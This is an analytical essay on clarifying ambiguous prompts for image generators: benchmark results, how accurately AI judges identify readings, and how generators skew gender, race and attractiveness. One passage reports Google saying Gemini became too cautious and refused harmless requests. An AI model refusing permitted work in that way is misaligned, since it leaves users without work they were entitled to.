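Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022 and this version of Sana is small. Nobody appears to have published TAB results for the leading image generators of 2026, which are much better at following prompts in general. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 generators from 1 to 10 on how well their images matched the prompt. GPT Image 2 scored 8.96, Nano Banana Pro 8.65 and the older GPT Image 1 5.48. But leading models still do poorly on harder prompts. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), which tests prompts at the limits of what generators can do, Nano Banana Pro scored 40.0 on the lenient measure and 23.9 on the strict one.

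Better generators should make clarification more valuable. Given an unclarified prompt with two mutually exclusive readings, even a perfect generator would score only 50%, because it would have to guess which one the user meant. With a clarification it would score 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. Yamaki and colleagues measured a gain of 5 to 7 points. Much of the shortfall probably comes from generators that failed to draw what the clarified prompt described.

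Some evidence suggests that newer generators can produce the intended image from a clear prompt. To build LaViSA, Lee and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 sentences with only one clear reading. Two people who had not helped build the dataset then saw each image with the possible readings and picked the reading that fit best. They chose the intended one for 92.9% of the images, including 92.5% for prepositional phrases and 89.6% for ellipsis, the type with such poor results in 2023. These figures somewhat overstate how well DALL-E 3 did, because the researchers inspected the data by hand at each step, and a person choosing between two readings will often be right even if the image shows neither clearly.

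When real users used the trained assistant in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, the written description's similarity to a full description of the photograph rose by 0.0350, but the image's similarity to the photograph itself rose by only 0.0160. The two similarity scales aren't strictly comparable, but the results are also consistent with a generator that loses part of what the user has clarified.

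### How well models can judge the images

An automatic judge has to recognize which reading a picture shows, and LaViSA tests this skill. The table shows how often people and two leading models picked the intended reading. Guessing would be right 33% of the time for conjunction scope and 50% of the time for every other type of ambiguity.

| Ambiguity | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
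| Verb phrase | 96.5% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Prepositional phrase | 92.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Anaphora | 94.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Ellipsis | 89.6% | 83.2% | 71.1% |
| Adjective scope | 89.5% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Verb scope | 94.5% | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Conjunction scope | 93.3% | 85.0% | 73.0% |

Both models match people on prepositional phrases. This is reassuring for the 2026 retest, because its judges are even newer models. Those judges gave the same answer in 87.7% of cases. They agreed less on Stable Diffusion's images than on Sana's, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.65 versus 0.79.

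Ellipsis and conjunction scope are riskier to leave to a model. In "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat," the judge must work out from a still picture whether the cat is eating or being eaten. Lee and colleagues looked at the explanations that one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave for its mistakes. In one case, the model mistook a cat for the prey because the cat was a step ahead of a lion, when both were chasing a chicken. In another, a pen tucked into a girl's clothes seems to have misled the model about what she was holding. The second kind of mistake could also affect prepositional-phrase prompts, many of which are ambiguous about who has a bag.

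Judging errors change the size of the gain that an experiment finds. Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer at the same rate *e* whether the true answer is "yes" or "no." Then:

*Measured gain = true gain × (1 − 2e)*

GPT-5.2 had a 6% error rate on prepositional phrases, which would make a true gain of 20 percentage points appear as about 18. Its error rate on ellipsis was 29%, which would reduce the same gain to about 8. These estimates are rough, because choosing between readings is a different task from answering a yes/no question, and some of the errors come from unclear images.

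ViLT is much older than any of these models, and its accuracy on individual TAB images is unknown. Even Gemma3-4B, a small open model from 2025, picked the right reading only 51.0% of the time on LaViSA. It got every image right for only 9.1% of the sentences, fewer than random guessing would, which suggests that it often chose the same reading whatever the picture showed. With a judge like that, clarified and unclarified prompts would get almost the same scores. If ViLT made many such errors, the true benefit of clarification in 2023 was larger than its scores showed.

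## What clarification does for fairness when identity is left open

The prompt "an image of a doctor" leaves out details such as the doctor's gender, age and skin color, but a realistic picture has to show somebody. Mehrabi and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness because the generator fills in those details from patterns in its training data, which may follow stereotypes. Given "doctor talking to a nurse," for instance, it might produce mostly male doctors and female nurses. If the system asks the user first, the user chooses these details instead.

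### Where the missing details come from

The claim about training data is well supported. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) argues that a model given an underspecified prompt will probably fall back on correlations in its training data. In its example, the prompt "a boss addressing workers" might produce a masculine-looking boss. Such gaps are common in English because a writer can describe people without mentioning their gender. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* likewise explains that generative models are trained to match their training data, including its biases, and reports that filtering the data created or amplified some demographic biases.

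*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes how software labeled the people in a large public collection of captioned images. Men outnumbered women. White people were the largest racial group, at about 28% of the people labeled, roughly four times the share of the next largest group. The software failed to assign a race to more than half of the people.

### How recent generators depict people

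Training data is probably not the whole explanation, because two leading generators showed opposite tendencies. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestri tested GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as available in January 2026. He ran each of four prompts 400 times on each generator, producing 3,200 images. The prompts specified nothing about the person's identity. Software estimated the gender, race and age of the person in each image.

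| Prompt (plus "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The generators agreed much more about race. The software classified 96.9% of GPT's people and 95.9% of Gemini's as white.

Audits of occupations also find large skews. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) covered 20 occupations and four versions of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. (This is Shesh Narayan Gupta, not Rahul Gupta.) Each version generated 20 images for each of five phrasings per occupation, for a total of 8,000 images. Men appeared in 76.4% of them. Women make up 48% of US scientists but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version. The share of men rose from 77% in the oldest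 version to 81% in Stable Diffusion XL, then fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

The skew sometimes favors women. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports that six open models drew every nurse as a woman. Five of them drew 92% to 100% of surgeons as men, but the sixth, FLUX, drew mostly women. Studies of the same generator can also conflict. DALL-E 3 drew women in only 3.2% of its images of gender-balanced occupations in *The Digital Mirror* (2025), yet *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) describes it as favoring women in several roles. The two studies covered different occupations, which may explain part of the conflict.

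The risk that Mehrabi and colleagues described is real, but its direction depends on the generator, the occupation and even whether the prompt says "someone" or "an individual." Users can't easily predict what a generator will assume, which strengthens the case for asking them to clarify.

### The florist and the diplomat

Mehrabi and colleagues illustrated the effect of clarifying TAB's fairness prompts with images of a florist from OpenAI's DALL-E and a diplomat from DALL-E Mega. Each generator received the original prompt and four clarified versions, which added that the person "is a male," "is a female," "is an old man" or "has a dark skin color." They concluded that specifying people's identities can produce more diverse images.

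The researchers' claim about diversity is true in a limited sense. The variety came from the researchers, who asked for four different people, while a user with one florist in mind would ask only for that person. They support the claim with examples and did not count how often each gender, age group or skin color appeared before and after clarification.

The usual stereotype of a florist is a woman, and about 65% of US florists are women. But men appeared in 51% to 69% of the florist images that Gupta and Brown generated, depending on the version. Someone who wanted a typical American florist might therefore need to ask for a woman.

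### When faithful images add up to a skewed set

Clarification could help a particular user get the image they wanted, and it could also help produce a fair spread of people across the images that many users receive. Achieving the first goal does not guarantee the second.

Suppose a generator draws men for 90 of every 100 doctors when nobody specifies a gender. 100 users each request one doctor, and the system asks whether they want a man or a woman. The generator draws the gender each user chooses, and for users with no preference it still draws men 90% of the time.

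| Users | Want a woman | Want a man | No preference | Male doctors drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 58 |
| Group B | 5 | 85 | 10 | 94 |

In Group A, asking reduces the number of male doctors from 90 to 58. In Group B, it raises the number to 94, although every user who had a preference got what they wanted. The general rule is:

*Share of men = share of users who ask for a man + (share with no preference × the generator's usual share of men)*

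Asking therefore makes men less common only if the users who have a preference choose men less often than the generator does by default. Mehrabi and colleagues did not study whether users do this. In their experiment, the person playing the user worked through TAB's readings one at a time, so "male" and "female" came up equally often by design.

Their faithfulness score doesn't reveal the problem either. If each gender is the intended one equally often, four male doctors get the same 50% baseline score for an unclarified prompt as two men and two women. The score also misses the problem when prompts are clarified, since a generator that followed every request would score 100% with both Group A and Group B. Testing fairness requires counting who appears in the images and comparing the counts with some target.

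### More traits than questions

If gender, age and skin color each have two values, there are eight possible combinations for one person (2 × 2 × 2) and 64 for a doctor and a nurse together (8 × 8). The benchmark's fairness setups describe one trait at a time, so they can't express "a young woman with dark skin" as a single reading.

Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed TIED for combinations of traits, which they left to later work. They wrote that they aimed to showcase some of the more prominent problems.

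The number of combinations is a bigger problem for lists than for questions. VS-TIED would need 64 setups to show every combination for the doctor and the nurse, whereas six yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. But QA-TIED stops after one question, so a user who specifies a woman still leaves her age and skin color to the generator. If the generator behaved like those in Balestri's audit, she would probably be white and fairly young (the average estimated age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT).

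Most people would not think to ask about some traits, such as attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2. Their prompts specified a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and an occupation, but never mentioned looks. They had 550 US adults rate a sample of the faces alongside photographs of real people. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, the raters found the generated faces more attractive than the real ones, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

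The researchers also scored the faces with software trained on human ratings. On both main measures, every generator's faces from prompts for white people scored higher on average than its faces from prompts for Black people. The gap was about twice as large as in photographs of real people, so a general tendency of the software to score white faces higher does not fully explain it. However, the software's scores matched human ratings only moderately well. If the finding is right, a user who asks for a Black doctor and gets one can still receive a picture shaped by a bias that no question about race would reveal.

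### Varying identity without asking

Companies can also try to correct the skew themselves. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 2 on July 18, 2022 (ForkLog, *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, 2022). OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that applies when a prompt mentions a person but not their race or gender, as in "firefighter." It was meant to make the images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the underlying percentages, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

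The change came four months before Mehrabi and colleagues posted their preprint, so some of the images they generated from unclarified prompts with OpenAI's model may already have reflected the correction.

Google's experience shows how the approach can fail. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's generation of images of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. The images that caused the outcry included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

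Raghavan still defended the original aim, since Gemini has users all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Automatic variation also takes no effort from the user, whereas a prompt for a doctor and a nurse would require six questions to settle just three traits each. Even with the trained assistant in the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, people spent over seven minutes on each image. Many users have no preference about a doctor's gender, and a company producing thousands of stock pictures can't answer questions about each one.

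Another argument for automatic variation is that images affect people other than the user. In a hiring simulation with 570 US adults, Alvero and colleagues mixed either AI-generated faces or ordinary photographs in with real job candidates. Participants who saw the AI faces rated the same real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and chose fewer of them for interviews. The researchers had picked AI faces that people found especially attractive, so typical ones might have a weaker effect. The experiment was about looks, not gender or race, but it suggests that satisfying the user is not the only thing that matters.

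The main argument for asking is that the user knows what the picture is for. A teacher illustrating a lesson on Vikings and an artist reimagining them might type the same prompt but want different pictures. Asking also makes the choice visible, whereas a hidden adjustment can change a picture without the user knowing why. Adjustments are also hard to calibrate. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, prompts designed to increase diversity led DALL-E 3 to draw only women as chief executives and software engineers, and Grok-2 to draw few or no white people in several occupations.

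Asking would not have solved all of Gemini's problems, though. A system that asks whether a Viking should be Black or white makes much the same mistake as one that varies the Viking's race automatically, because both ignore the historical context. Both approaches need a way to tell when identity is really open, and TIED does not provide one.

### Letting users see or set the mix

Hutchinson and colleagues proposed two further options. The first, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out," answers one prompt with a set of images covering its possible meanings. Someone who asks for a boss would see several different people. The user can pick from these without answering any questions, but someone still has to decide which possibilities to include. The second, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out," keeps the picture as vague as the prompt, for example by drawing a stick figure or showing the boss from behind. This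 avoids choosing an identity but doesn't help someone who needs a realistic portrait.

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose a target for a whole set of images, such as equal shares of each skin tone or the makeup of a country's workforce. A language model then writes prompts for the different groups in those proportions. When the target specifies skin tones, the researchers measure how far the images miss it:

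*Alignment error = the sum, over all groups, of (actual share − target share)²*

The same formula works for gender. With a target of half men and half women, the invented generator's original 90 men give an error of 0.32. Group A's 58 men reduce it to about 0.01, and Group B's 94 raise it to 0.39. The florist and diplomat examples lack this kind of measurement.

Whether the images count as fair depends on the target, which is a value judgment. In a small test by Gupta and Brown, 14 of the 20 firefighters GPT-image-1 generated were men. That is too many for an equal split but too few to match the US workforce, in which 92% of firefighters are men. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found that standard measures of bias only partly matched users' own ratings of five generators.

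A system could combine these approaches by following users' stated preferences and applying a declared target to everyone else. With an equal split for users who have no preference, Group A would get 50 male doctors out of 100, while Group B would still get 90. Even if the system drew a woman for every Group B user without a preference, 85 of the doctors would be men, and it could reduce that number further only by overriding some users' requests.
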